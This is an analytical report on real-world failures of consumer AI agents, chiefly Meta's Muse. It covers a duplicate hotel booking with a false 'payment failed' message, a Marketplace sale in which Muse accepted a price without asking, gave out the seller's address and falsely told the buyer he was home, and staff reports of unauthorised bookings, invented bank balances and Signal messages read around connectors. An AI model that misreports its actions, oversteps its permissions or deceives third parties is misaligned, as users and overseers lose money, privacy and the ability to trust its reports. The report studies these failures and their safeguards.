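3. The system sends back a confirmation page, but the agent never receives it or misreads it. The connection may drop, or the agent may take its screenshot while the old page is still showing.
4. **The agent concludes that the booking failed.**
5. It fills in the form again and clicks the button again.
6. The system treats this as a new order and stores a second booking.

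The mistake is in step 4. An error after the click can mean that the request never arrived, or that it arrived and only the reply got lost. The agent may see the same page in both cases, but it should try again only in the first.

The reply can be lost when a session expires. Marriott's reservation pages include a notice for this that asks the customer to click "Continue" to refresh the page and resume the booking. When Muse books on an airline's site, it hands over to the user for logins and approvals, according to the travel trade publication PhocusWire, and a session could expire during a pause like that. A person who had just paid would probably hesitate before starting again. It is unknown whether Muse ever saw Marriott's notice.

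After an error, an agent should check whether the booking exists instead of guessing. Suppose, using invented failure rates, that it makes 1,000 bookings, of which 20 fail and 10 succeed but the agent never gets the reply. It sees 30 errors. Never retrying leaves 20 people without a room, while retrying every time creates 10 duplicates. Each error is twice as likely to be a failed booking as a lost reply, but if a duplicate costs $408, always retrying costs $4,080, or $136 per error, which is much more than looking up the booking would cost.

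### Idempotent requests

Payment systems' standard remedy for lost replies is the idempotent request, which has the same effect whether a program sends it once or several times. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by two degrees is not.

Repeating a hotel order books another room. Programmers can prevent this by making the order idempotent, so that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. The program creates a random identifier, called a key, for each order and sends it with the request. The server takes the payment and stores the result under that key. If the reply gets lost, the program resends the request with the same key, and the server returns the stored result without taking the money again. The program never has to work out whether the first attempt succeeded. Stripe offers developers keys of this kind.

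Every retry of an order has to use the same key. If the software creates a new key each time it retries, the server treats the retry as a new order. A key on the payment doesn't prevent a duplicate booking unless the hotel's system also uses one.

An agent clicking through a web page usually controls no such key. It submits a name, dates and a card number, and a second identical form could be a mistake or a request for another room. Some sites disable the button after the first click, or hide a one-time code in the form so that they can ignore a double click. Neither measure reliably prevents a duplicate booking if the agent reloads the page and starts again, because the reloaded page has a working button and a new code.

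Muse can use both kinds of route. The marketing news site PPC Land contrasts Muse's browser mode, which fills in forms as a person would, with its Shopify and Stripe routes, which exchange structured data through purpose-built interfaces. Kaziukėnas, an analyst quoted there, considers browsing for products slow and fragile but possible almost anywhere. Structured data gives developers a place to put a key, but it doesn't prevent duplicates on its own.

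Muse probably booked the Marriott through its browser. PhocusWire reports that its travel connector, from Duffel, offered flights but not accommodation at launch. In that case, Stripe could have handled the payment correctly without preventing the second booking. A single-use card number might not have prevented it either. It should block a second charge, but a hotel can reserve a room without charging the card and take payment at the desk, which would be consistent with an account showing two bookings and one charge.

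### Checks that would have caught it

Three records could have shown that something was wrong.

| Record | Would it show the first payment? | Would it show the second booking? | Could Muse reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card statement | Yes | Only if the hotel had charged for it | Only with access to the bank or card account |
| Confirmation emails | Usually | Yes, as a second email | Only with access to the mailbox |
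| List of bookings | Not always | Yes | Yes, if it had booked through a signed-in Marriott account |

The journalist relied on the card charge, which proved that Muse's report was false. But he couldn't tell from a single charge that a second room was booked. Nobody has reported whether he had connected his bank to Muse.

Confirmation emails would have been more useful, because a hotel normally sends one for each booking, with its own booking number. Some people give Muse access to their email, as Tan did with his Gmail account, but it is unclear whether the journalist had done so.

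The list of bookings is the best of the three, since it is the hotel's own record and Muse would already have been on the website. Marriott's site has a "My Trips" page for account holders and a separate page for looking up a reservation. If Muse booked as a guest, the lookup page may not have helped, because such pages usually require a confirmation number, which Muse wouldn't have if the reply got lost. Muse could still have phoned the hotel, as it phoned Tan's insurer.

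Muse produced a confirmation number after it saw the screenshot. If that number belonged to a booking Muse had already made, Muse could probably have found it before telling the journalist that the payment had failed.

An agent that checks immediately, finds no booking and books again can still create a duplicate, because a new booking may take a minute or two to appear. It should wait, check again and, if it still can't tell whether the first booking went through, ask the user before doing anything else.

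### The false report

The duplicate booking and the false report are separate faults, and either can happen alone. If an agent books twice and says so, the user can cancel one room, often for free if the stay is some way off. A user who is told that a successful booking failed may well book somewhere else and end up with two reservations.

The two are costlier together because the false report removes the user's reason to look for the duplicate. Someone who believes that a payment failed is unlikely to ring the hotel to ask how many rooms they have. Many hotel rates allow free cancellation until a day or two before arrival. A duplicate that the user discovers the same evening may therefore cost nothing, while one discovered at check-in may cost a night or the whole stay. The journalist noticed the charge in time, and the hotel cooperated. (Had it refused, he might have tried Link's purchase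 protections, which Meta says cover Muse, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.)

Muse's error message made two claims that needed different evidence. Muse could have based the claim that the transaction had failed on the web page, which it may have misread. But it could have known whether the card had been debited only from the bank, Stripe or the hotel. If it inferred the second claim from the first, it presented a guess as a fact. It would have been better to report that the site showed an error after the click, and that the payment might or might not have gone through. That would have prompted him to check his card account.

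A confirmation step would have let Fowler refuse the eggs, but it offers much less protection here. Muse is supposed to ask the user to confirm a purchase, according to Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel*. If Muse had reported the failure and asked to try again, the journalist would have had good reason to agree, because he still wanted the room and thought he hadn't paid for it. The request would have protected him only if it had warned that the first attempt might have succeeded.

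Some evidence suggests that Muse's false reports go beyond this one test. Meta employees wrote in internal posts that Muse had given users "made-up information about purchases", according to a November Reuters report, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026). Reuters reviewed the posts itself, and Meta's staff had little reason to invent faults in their own product. It is unclear from this phrase how many purchases were involved or whether any were duplicates. Muse had more than 10 million downloads by then, so even a rare fault could affect many people.

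Meta does not appear to have responded publicly to the hotel test. It could estimate how common the fault is by comparing Muse's activity logs with Stripe's payment records and counting the cases where Muse reported a failure after a payment succeeded.

Outside researchers could also measure it, using a dummy hotel site that stores each booking and then shows an error page. They could count how often an agent books again and how often it wrongly tells the user that nothing happened. An ordinary success rate can miss both faults. Muse, for example, would have passed a test that checked only whether the journalist had a room in Santa Monica for the right two nights.

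## Muse and the Marketplace sale the seller did not know about

Later in September 2026, Muse agreed to sell a keyboard for Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto. It gave the buyer Robb's home address and told him that Robb was in, but Robb was out and did not know he had a buyer. Muse had given false information to its own user in the hotel test, and this time it also misled the buyer, who drove half an hour for nothing.

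The evidence is good by the standards of consumer complaints. Robb ran the experiment himself and posted screenshots that include the buyer's messages. Grantham-Philips (2026) interviewed him about three weeks later for the Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. Robb earns his living from posts about technology, so he had some incentive to tell a good story, but Meta does not appear to have disputed the main events.

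### The missed pickup

Robb had listed a used Logitech keyboard for C$15 on Facebook Marketplace. On September 26 he let Muse handle his listings for the day. A man named Usman offered C$10, and Muse accepted without asking Robb. According to CSDN's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, a Chinese account based on the screenshots, Usman agreed to collect the keyboard from the building between 8 and 10 that evening because messages from Robb's account had ruled out meeting elsewhere.

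1. At about 9:15 p.m. Usman arrived with his wife and daughter. He sent several messages and a photo of the door.
2. At 9:27 Muse replied, "Yep, I'm here!"
3. At 9:38 Usman left. He gave Robb a negative rating.
4. At 10:27 Robb's account sent Usman an apology, which blamed something that had come up and offered him another day.

Usman answered that he would reconsider only if Robb brought the keyboard to him.

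It is unclear from the screenshots whether Robb or Muse wrote the apology, because messages from Robb's account look the same whoever writes them. CSDN attributes it to Robb, but *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screenshot in which Muse told Robb that it had sent an apology itself. If Muse wrote this one, the excuse was its second false statement to Usman that evening.

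### What Robb had allowed

According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, a site by the commentator Markus Brinsa, Robb entered his address as the pickup location, along with pickup times and payment options. He told Muse to keep its conversations with buyers "short, casual, and human". When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, it offered two choices, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", and he chose the second. He has since said that the permission settings were partly to blame and that the prompt was easy to overlook.

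Robb took "Allow Always" to mean that Muse could answer messages without checking each one with him, but he expected it to ask him before accepting an offer.

| What Muse did | What made it possible | Robb's position |
|---|---|---|
| Answered buyers | "Allow Always" | He had allowed this |
| Accepted C$10 | Control of the replies | He expected Muse to ask first |
| Sent the address | He had entered it as the pickup location | He had not agreed to Muse sending it to buyers |
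| Arranged a visit | He had entered pickup times | Muse did not ask him about the visit |
| Said he was at home | Control of the replies | He was out and knew nothing about it |

Giving out the address is the most debatable of these. A buyer eventually needs to know the pickup location, and a friend managing the listing would probably have given it to someone who had agreed to buy, but would also have told Robb that somebody was coming.

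Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, warns that an agent allowed to answer messages by itself may treat that as permission to disclose private details and agree to meetings. Muse similarly told Robb that it had taken the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies together as permission to send the address, and added, "I never asked you for consent to do so." This explanation fits the events, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

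The price is a clearer case, because an agent can type "yes" to an offer without having any information about which offers are acceptable. Robb stood to lose only C$5, but that was a third of the asking price, and Meta also advertises Muse as a way to get more money for a used car.

Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that using an agent is like handing someone "your keys and a to-do list". The keys are the agent's access, and the list is what it is authorized to do. Robb's list was vague, and the prompt didn't clarify it because it offered only "once" or "always". Meta could have let him choose separately whether Muse could answer questions, accept a price, give out the address or arrange a visit. Making a few choices at the start would be much less tiring than approving every message.

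Before sending the address, Muse could also have asked Robb one question that included the buyer's name, the price and the time. Robb would then have known about the visit in time to be at home or cancel it. As with the cancelled flight, a check before payment would not have helped.

### Meta's investigation

David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, wrote on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse "was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) points out that Singleton's statement does not explain what happened in Robb's case. The statement does suggest that other users had complained within three weeks of the launch.

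Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer had turned up. He and Singleton could both be right. Muse's logs presumably contain a request for permission and Robb's answer, "Allow Always", so in that sense Muse had asked. Robb is complaining that nobody asked him about this particular buyer, price or visit. An investigator who looked only for a recorded approval would find nothing wrong, and Meta may have cleared Muse in some of the earlier cases for the same reason.

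Meta contacted Robb to discuss what went wrong, but it does not appear to have published any findings. Sood thought in September that the screenshots alone could not show whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. Muse's explanation to Robb makes it more likely that it did, but the exact wording of the prompt he accepted would be better evidence.

### Why telling Muse to stop may not be enough

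That night Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and Muse apologised. He also told it to stop sharing his address, then tested the instruction with friends. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, Muse shared the address again. This is a second-hand report of an informal test, so it doesn't show how often the instruction fails. But if the report is right, the instruction did not reliably stop Muse from sharing the address.

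The model receives an instruction typed into a conversation as text, possibly along with Meta's own instructions, the details of the listing and the buyer's latest question. It has learned to follow users' instructions and usually does, but this isn't guaranteed. When a buyer asks where to come, the model may disclose the address despite being told to withhold it, because the address is in the listing and the general aim is to sell the keyboard.

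The instruction may not reach the part of Muse that answers buyers. Muse called the 9:27 message "my auto-reply", which could mean that a separate process handles Marketplace conversations. That process might not receive what Robb types in his own chat with Muse. An agent that runs for a long time may also have to shorten or drop old messages, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Nobody outside Meta knows whether either happened.

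Muse's apology did not show that anything had changed, since the model generates apologies the same way it generates any other message. "Allow Always" was still in force unless Robb changed the permission. Sentinel, the program that checks what Muse sends out, may have kept treating the replies as approved.

Even an instruction that works 95% of the time would protect a home address poorly. If 20 buyers asked for the address, Muse would have about a 64% chance of giving it to at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). Bhatia relies on the same kind of instruction to stop Instinct from sending emails without his approval.

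Meta could instead impose a technical limit by storing the address where the model can't read it. The model would write a placeholder in its reply, and ordinary software would insert the address only after Robb had approved the buyer. Because the model would never receive the address, it couldn't disclose it even if it misread his instructions. Searching outgoing messages for the address would be a weaker safeguard, because the model could still describe the building and the street corner.

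This works only if the agent has no access to the address from the start. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that users can withdraw an agent's access later but there is "no taking back" data it has already seen.

A minimum price is harder to enforce in a chat because the software has to interpret ordinary language, such as "Sure, ten works", before it can block it, and may get it wrong. Stopping an agent from making things up about its user is harder still. Meta could block statements about where the user is, but not every other false statement that might satisfy a buyer.

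### The buyer's position

Usman had no reason to think he was dealing with software. The messages came from Robb's account in the first person, and Robb's request for a casual, human tone made them more convincing. That request may also help explain the false reply. "Yep, I'm here!" is a natural short, friendly answer when someone outside asks whether the seller is there, and Muse could write it without knowing where Robb was.

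A confirmation step protects the agent's user, who in this case was Robb. Usman could not see what Robb had approved, or whether Robb had read any of the messages. A label on automated replies would have let Usman ask Robb to confirm personally before setting out with his family. Sellers might dislike such a label, since buyers could haggle harder with software or ignore it. Restaurant staff who answer a call from an agent may also find it hard to tell whom they are dealing with.

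Robb later told Usman that Muse had taken over his Marketplace account, and the two made amends. The negative rating harmed Robb, perhaps lastingly. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would summarise sellers' ratings at the top of their Marketplace profiles, in the same update that introduced AI replies to buyers' questions. People post more than 3.5 million listings a day in the United States and Canada, so failures in even a small share of them could waste many buyers' time.

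### Reports from Meta's own employees

Meta employees made similar complaints that Muse had gone beyond what they thought they had allowed. Paul first reported these for Reuters on November 18, in the same article as the complaints about invented purchases. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions, many from a group where staff report problems to the Muse team. Later articles, such as *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026), summarise the Reuters report, so they are not independent evidence.

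PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) is another summary. An unauthorised booking would be the closest parallel to Robb's sale, but it is unclear from the headline what Muse booked, how much the booking cost or what the employee had asked for.

The reports of access to private apps are much more detailed. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She said she had definitely not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones. Signal encrypts messages in transit, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt them before displaying them. An app that can read notifications can therefore read any message text they contain.

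Reuters then reproduced the access with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that researches the social effects of AI. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it bypassed Meta's connector tool. It used notifications on an Android phone, and screenshots and accessibility settings meant for people with disabilities on an Apple laptop. These tests confirm that Muse could reach the messages, but they don't show how often it does so without a request.

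They also show that users can't rely on connectors alone to limit an agent, because a broader permission can give it access to an app the user chose not to connect.

Other employees received messages about product orders they had not placed and a childcare request they had not made. One man, who used Muse for fishing weather and tides, received two bank balances, $2,722.58 and $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Reuters could not establish whether they did. A model can invent figures that are exact to the cent, so the precise amounts don't show that the balances were real. An invented balance would not expose anyone's finances, but a user who believed it might spend money they didn't have.

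Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents". He said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant, and that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, information the model had made up, which Meta had already addressed. His answer on permissions leaves much the same disagreement as Robb's case, in which the user had approved a broad permission during setup but did not expect Muse to use it that way.

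Two dozen posts can't show how common these faults are, especially as many came from a group set up to collect problems. About a quarter of people with Muse accounts use it each day, so it is evidently useful to many of them. In the week of the Reuters report, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data, after an *Inc.* columnist accused Meta's Muse of reading private chats on his Mac.

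## Refunds, savings and everyday errands in reviewers' tests

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a consumer agent claiming a refund for the wrong item or amount, accepting credit instead of cash, or falsely reporting that a refund was on its way. The closest is Instinct's cancellation of a flight when the user had asked only about the terms. Documented successes are also scarce. BriefTea's summary of a *Sydney Morning Herald* article lists chasing refunds among Instinct's abilities but gives no example. Instinct did contact airlines for Bhatia about missing loyalty points, which is a similar errand, but that is only the first step in a claim.

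This lack of cases is weak evidence that agents handle refunds well. A shopper who gets back $70 when the shop owed $80 may never check, whereas a traveller will find out about a cancelled flight at the airport, if not before. If the shop pays nothing, the shopper will probably blame the shop rather than the agent.

### A disputed $25,000 ring

The closest well-described mistake involves a chatbot that gave advice, not an agent acting in a user's account. In *Using AI to write complaint letters?*, Couch-Friedman (2026) describes a cruise passenger, Amanda L., who bought a $25,000 ring in the ship's jewellery shop and regretted it after she got home. She gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude the shop's appraisal, a photo of the ring and what she remembered the salespeople saying. Claude told her that she had overpaid, was the victim of fraud and should dispute the charge immediately.

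Amanda phoned her card company and repeated what Claude had told her. The company put the charge on hold that night while it investigated. A dispute like this can end in a chargeback, in which the bank reverses a card payment. But Amanda had bought the ring willingly and still had it, and Couch-Friedman points out that regret is not grounds for breaking a contract. Couch-Friedman thinks Claude reached its conclusion because of how Amanda framed the question.

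An agent with access to Amanda's card account might have filed the dispute itself. A confirmation step would not have helped much, because she believed the advice and would presumably have approved the claim. The advice was wrong about what the shop owed her, and users who ask an AI system that question often can't correct the answer.

Couch-Friedman, who takes up travellers' complaints for the website The Points Guy, says she now sees many AI-written letters that cite non-existent laws, demand inflated compensation and accuse companies of fraud. Companies often ignore these letters and may blacklist some of the customers who send them. She hears mainly from people whose complaints have failed, so she can't tell from them how often such letters work. An agent that sent one from its user's mailbox would be making those accusations in the user's name.

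### Why a refund is harder than a purchase

A purchase normally ends within minutes with a confirmation page, but a refund depends on conditions the agent has to find and on a company that would usually prefer to keep the money.

Even the refund amount can be hard to work out. Suppose a customer orders a $100 coat and a $50 scarf with $30 off the total, pays $120, and returns the coat because it doesn't fit. If the shop spreads the discount over both items in proportion to their prices, it owes the customer $80. If the discount applied only to orders over $100, the shop may withdraw it, charge the full $50 for the scarf and refund $70. An agent that claims the coat's full $100 price is asking for too much under either rule, while one that accepts $70 without reading the terms may cost its user $10.

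An agent that asks the user before acting, as is usually advised, can miss a return deadline if the user is slow to answer. The return period may run from the day of the order or the day of delivery. The company may also check that it is dealing with its customer, for instance by sending a code to the customer's phone. If the agent can't get the code, it has to bring in the user, perhaps in the middle of a call.

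A company can refuse a refund request or offer something else, such as $90 in store credit instead of $80 in cash. An agent told to get back as much as possible may take the credit, although it is worth little to someone who never shops there again. Accepting it may also settle the claim for good. The agent therefore needs to ask the user before it accepts any settlement, even though the user isn't paying anything.

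The agent also can't know when the conversation ends whether the money will arrive. "Refund processed" may mean only that the shop has approved the refund, and the bank may take several more days to credit it. An accurate report would distinguish between a refund that has been requested, approved or received. Only the account statement can confirm that the money has arrived, so the agent has to check it days later for the right amount.

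Muse can work in the background, which should suit it to this kind of follow-up, but some of its unprompted messages have been false. Constantin (2026), in *'An extreme privacy violation'*, reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues in early November that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it apparently made up messages in response, tending towards subjects such as money and security. The reported examples include bank balances but not refunds. Still, a user expecting an $80 refund would have little reason to doubt a message that it had arrived.

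Agents can also make bookings that users then want refunded. Constantin mentions a Meta employee who said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. This is probably the unauthorised booking in PYMNTS' headline. A refund may have depended on the goodwill of Airbnb or the host. Neither the price nor the outcome is public.

### The $1,000 claim and the $35 result

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, promoted Muse in September 2026 by claiming it could save a user $1,000. Participants in the #MuseMoneyChallenge reported that Muse had found them cheaper insurance, forgotten subscriptions and unused gift cards. Eric Hal Schwartz tried Muse for TechRadar's *Meta's chief AI officer says its Muse AI can save you $1,000* and saved $35. He still found that it could be impressive for people willing to let it into their lives, but noticed that many of the early examples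 came from Meta employees.

Schwartz's result is better evidence than a promotional post because he would have had a story whatever Muse found. But it covers only one household, and how much an agent can save depends on how much its user was wasting. Promotional posts can mislead even if they are all true. If one user in a thousand saved $1,000, a million users would produce a thousand true success stories, even if everyone else saved nothing.

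Total savings also depend on how people count them. Cancelling a $15 monthly subscription saves $15 if the user counts one month, or $180 if they count a year. Savings of about $84 a month add up to $1,000 in a year. A gift card found in an old email is useful, but the user already owned it. Cheaper insurance may cover less. When Muse only points out a subscription, the user saves nothing until somebody cancels it.

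A fair total would subtract the cost of the agent's mistakes and the price of the agent itself. One Instinct user reported a $200 restaurant fee, which is nearly six times a $35 saving. The agent may be free for many people. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) used about 6% of his weekly free allowance per day, or 42% over a week. People who need more can pay $20 a month, so a $35 saving would cover less than two months.

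Meta could test Wang's claim by choosing users at random, following their accounts for a year and counting only money they received or stopped paying. It does not appear to have published such a test.

### Errands that went well

Tan's (2026) test for *The New York Times*, *I Gave My Life Over to Meta’s A.I. Agent*, is the most favourable of the detailed trials. He gave Muse dozens of tasks over two weeks, including ordering groceries, scheduling meetings, booking dinner and choosing his fantasy football line-ups. He concluded that it was the most useful AI app he had ever used.

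Tan's call to the dental insurer, Anthem, saved him time but not money. Muse phoned Anthem about ten minutes before ringing Tan to connect him, which spared him most of the wait. Muse's part ended when he came on the line, and Tan would have had to argue any dispute over a bill himself. This is a sensible division of labour, because the agent waited on the phone and left the decisions to him.

A successful call may not show what the software can do by itself, though. Hutchinson (2026), citing the technology news site 404 Media, reports in *Meta Muse uses human staff for some functions* that Muse hands some of its calls to Meta staff. Whether any staff took part in Tan's call is unclear. The user gets the errand done either way, but a reviewer who credits the model with a call that a person made will overestimate the model. A user may also be less willing to have a stranger read out their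 insurance number than to have software do it.

Radochia mostly used Muse to search and sort. He collects old electronics and asked it to check eBay twice a day for good deals. The first list was poor, with items in bad condition or of the wrong kind, so he told it to show only new listings that were in excellent condition or still boxed, and that he could buy without bidding. He writes that it then worked perfectly and saved him about 30 minutes a night. Muse also found an important message he had missed in his Gmail and kept track of whether he had replied. He remained unsure about letting it buy things.

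The bad first list did Radochia no harm because he read it and corrected the instructions. If he had asked Muse to buy the best deal it found each day, he might have received several broken organisers before he thought to specify their condition.

Elton Jones was similarly enthusiastic in Tom's Guide's *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts*, and could hardly believe how well Muse handled everything. Reminders and alerts suit an agent that runs all day, but they are hard to check, because a user who receives nine useful alerts can't see a tenth that Muse should have sent. Radochia had the same difficulty with his inbox. He knew that Muse had found a message he had missed, but he would have had to read every message himself to learn how many Muse had missed.

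### A parent's errands and what stopped them

Muse did much worse with a writer who gave it family paperwork. The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) retells the test without naming the writer or the original publication, so the details are second-hand. The test is still the most informative of these trials because the article gives a cause for nearly every failure.

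| Task | Result | Cause or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a cluttered inbox into a daily digest | Done | Muse picked out the important emails |
| Look for waste in credit card statements | Done | It flagged an unused subscription |
| Review a resting heart rate | Done | It used Apple Health data and suggested better sleep |
| Follow a Girl Scouts planning discussion | Failed | The discussion was on WhatsApp, which Muse couldn't see |
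| Organise a trampoline park birthday party | Failed | The task needed too much human judgement |
| Complete a school sign-up form | Failed | A Google login blocked it |
| Renew a Girl Scouts membership | Failed | The payment page timed out |
| Book an annual medical check-up | Failed | Muse couldn't get past insurance verification |
| Order cookies regularly, timed to a menstrual cycle | Failed | Period-tracking apps don't sync with Muse |

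Muse completed three of the four tasks that involved only reading and none of the five that required arranging, submitting or buying something. The sample is small, and an agent with a 45% success rate on the second kind of task would still fail all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). But the gap is consistent with the other trials, where reviewers gave much of their praise to searching, sorting and monitoring.

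The login wall is probably the most common of these obstacles. A site that uses Google's login sends visitors to Google to sign in, and Google may challenge a browser it doesn't recognise, such as one in Meta's data centre. Users can often solve this by signing in themselves, and it is unclear why that didn't work for the school form. The form may have required a particular account, or the writer may have reasonably felt that an errand that needed their help was no longer worth delegating.

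The page timeout is the most dangerous obstacle because the payment might have gone through anyway, as it did in the hotel test. Here Muse apparently just failed to renew the membership, which was annoying but much safer than paying again without checking.

Muse collected the writer's date of birth and the last four digits of their Social Security number before the medical booking stopped at insurance verification. Such checks compare the patient's details with the insurer's records and can fail over a small mismatch in a name or member number. The user may therefore disclose sensitive information and still have to phone the doctor's office. An agent could reduce this risk by first finding out everything the form requires and asking for the most sensitive details only if it can supply the rest.

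The WhatsApp failure is a little odd, since Meta owns WhatsApp, but limits on access can be good. A parent who wants help with a group chat might welcome the kind of access that alarmed the Meta employee who used Signal. The other parents in the chat, who would not have been asked, might not welcome it.

In the cookie order, Muse added same-day delivery fees that the user hadn't asked for, then corrected the mistake itself. Operator had left the priority fee on Fowler's egg order. One corrected order doesn't show that agents in general now avoid such extras.

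Some companies deliberately obstruct AI agents. In November 2026, United Airlines banned them from booking flights for customers, Stoltz reports in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (2026). The ban also covers handling reservations, according to Menon's *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026). If that includes cancellations, an agent may be unable to seek a United refund without breaking the airline's rules. Paul reports that some banks and retailers have also blocked agents. Improving the model can help with confusing forms, but not with a company's refusal to accept an agent as a customer's representative.

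### What one reviewer can find out

The reviewers reached different verdicts partly because they chose different errands. Radochia wanted a search of eBay, which anyone can read without an account, while the parent needed a school, a youth organisation and a doctor's surgery to accept forms and payments. A third reviewer could get almost any overall score by choosing more errands of one kind or the other. No such score would show how often Muse succeeds for people in general, because nobody knows what mix of errands people give it.

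Reviewers also tend to try each errand once. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each of ten tasks has about a 35% chance of completing all ten (0.9¹⁰), so a perfect score like the one Jones describes could come from an agent that fails one time in ten. That rate would be excellent for finding old electronics, but a daily errand would fail about three times a month, which few people would accept if it involved payments. Measuring the rate requires many attempts at the same task. Researchers do this in benchmarks, but reviewers seldom have time.

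One attempt can be quite good evidence about a fixed obstacle, however. If Muse has no access to WhatsApp, it will fail to read the Girl Scouts discussion every time until Meta or the user changes that. A payment page that times out may work an hour later, so a single failure there is weak evidence that it will fail again. The causes of the failures in the parent's test are therefore more useful than its score of three out of nine. A reader with a similar school form can expect similar trouble, whatever Muse's average success rate.

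Reviewers also watch an agent more closely than most users will after a few months. The hotel journalist checked his card, but someone who had used Muse without trouble for months might have believed the error message. To find out how much such mistakes cost ordinary users, a researcher would have to follow them for months and check their statements. The same study could also show how well agents handle refunds, since a shop may take longer to issue a refund than Radochia's whole trial lasted.

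## Restaurant bookings and the load on Resy

In August 2026 Resy temporarily suspended the account of JC Bahr-de Stefano, an investor at the venture capital firm Better Tomorrow Ventures, because his agent had checked for a table too often. The agent was looking for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a sought-after restaurant in Manhattan, and at one point sent about 200 requests an hour. Reading pages is usually harmless, but Resy judged this activity abnormal.

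These details come second-hand from *AI開始替消費者搶餐廳訂位 餐飲業者得先整理自己的訂位流程* (曾, 2026), a Taiwanese article that goes on to advertise a booking service. *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026) almost certainly describes the same case, though it doesn't name the man. Jackson puts the rate at "hundreds of times every hour of the day" and calls the penalty a ban, which sounds more permanent than a suspension.

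The agent was very probably Instinct. Neither article names it, but Direct Message News blames Instinct's booking attempts for a temporary suspension from Resy, and the CNN report that Jackson links to has both "instinct" and "resy" in its web address.

Neither account quotes Bahr-de Stefano's instructions or Resy's notice to him. If he asked the agent to keep looking until a table came up, the request was reasonable but left the agent to decide how often to check. A human assistant would tire of checking after a few dozen attempts. A confirmation step wouldn't have helped, because no individual check needed his approval.

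### How polling adds up

Polling is loading a page again and again to see whether something, such as a free table, has appeared. An agent that polls for a table works roughly like this:

1. It asks the site for tables on a certain date for a certain number of people.
2. The site looks up what is free at that moment and replies.
3. If nothing is free, the agent waits and asks again.
4. If a table appears, the agent tries to book it before anyone else does.

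At 200 requests an hour, the agent sends one every 18 seconds, or 4,800 a day if it runs nonstop. A diner who checked ten times a day would need about 16 months to check 4,800 times.

Polling for reservations is much older than today's agents. In 2014, a free site called TableSweep checked fully booked restaurants on OpenTable every five seconds and booked the first reservation that opened (Fortune, 2014). Market Realist reports that some resellers check for new reservations up to 100 times a minute, though it gives little support for the figure. The table compares these rates, assuming that each user's software polls separately and around the clock.

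| Who is checking | Interval | Checks per day | 1,000 such users together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keen diner | 2.4 hours | 10 | one every 9 seconds |
| Bahr-de Stefano's agent | 18 seconds | 4,800 | 56 a second |
| TableSweep | 5 seconds | 17,280 | 200 a second |
| The fastest resellers | 0.6 seconds | 144,000 | 1,667 a second |

A company of Resy's size can probably handle 56 requests a second. But Muse alone has had more than 10 million downloads, and if 1% of those users polled at this rate, Resy would receive about 5,600 requests a second, nearly all of which would end without a booking. Resy can't save much work by reusing stored answers, because a minute-old answer may list a table that has since been taken.

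Users also have a reason to make their agents poll faster. Suppose two agents are trying to book the same table, and one checks every 18 seconds and the other every five. The slower agent will find the table first only about 14% of the time (2.5 ÷ 18). If its user speeds it up to match, the chances become even. If both users then speed up their agents to check every second, the chances stay even, but the site receives about eight times as many requests as at the start.

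An agent company could avoid most of this load by checking once on behalf of all its users. If 1,000 users wanted the same table on the same evening, one check every 18 seconds would be enough. They would more likely want different evenings and party sizes, but covering 30 dates and four party sizes would take only about seven checks a second (120 ÷ 18) instead of 56. TableSweep probably worked this way, since it scanned restaurants rather than individual diners' requests. The company would then have to decide which user got the table, which may be awkward if they all pay the same subscription.

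Websites can also slow software down by returning a standard error, 429 "Too Many Requests", along with the number of seconds to wait. A well-built agent would wait that long and tell its user that the site had limited its requests. It is not publicly known whether Resy sent Bahr-de Stefano's agent any such warning.

### What Resy forbids

Resy has banned bots outright, according to *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026), which retells a *Guardian* report of November 28. Sources at Resy said it had banned multiple accounts that used bots to book tables at 4 Charles Prime Rib. Resy had already warned people who used automated agents that it would delete their accounts.

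These reports paraphrase the rule and leave its limits unclear. It might forbid all automation, including an agent that looks once and books a table as slowly as a person would. Or Resy might in practice act only against agents that send many requests. In Bahr-de Stefano's case, the frequency of requests seems to have drawn attention to the account. This is unsurprising, since a single booking by an agent looks much like any other booking.

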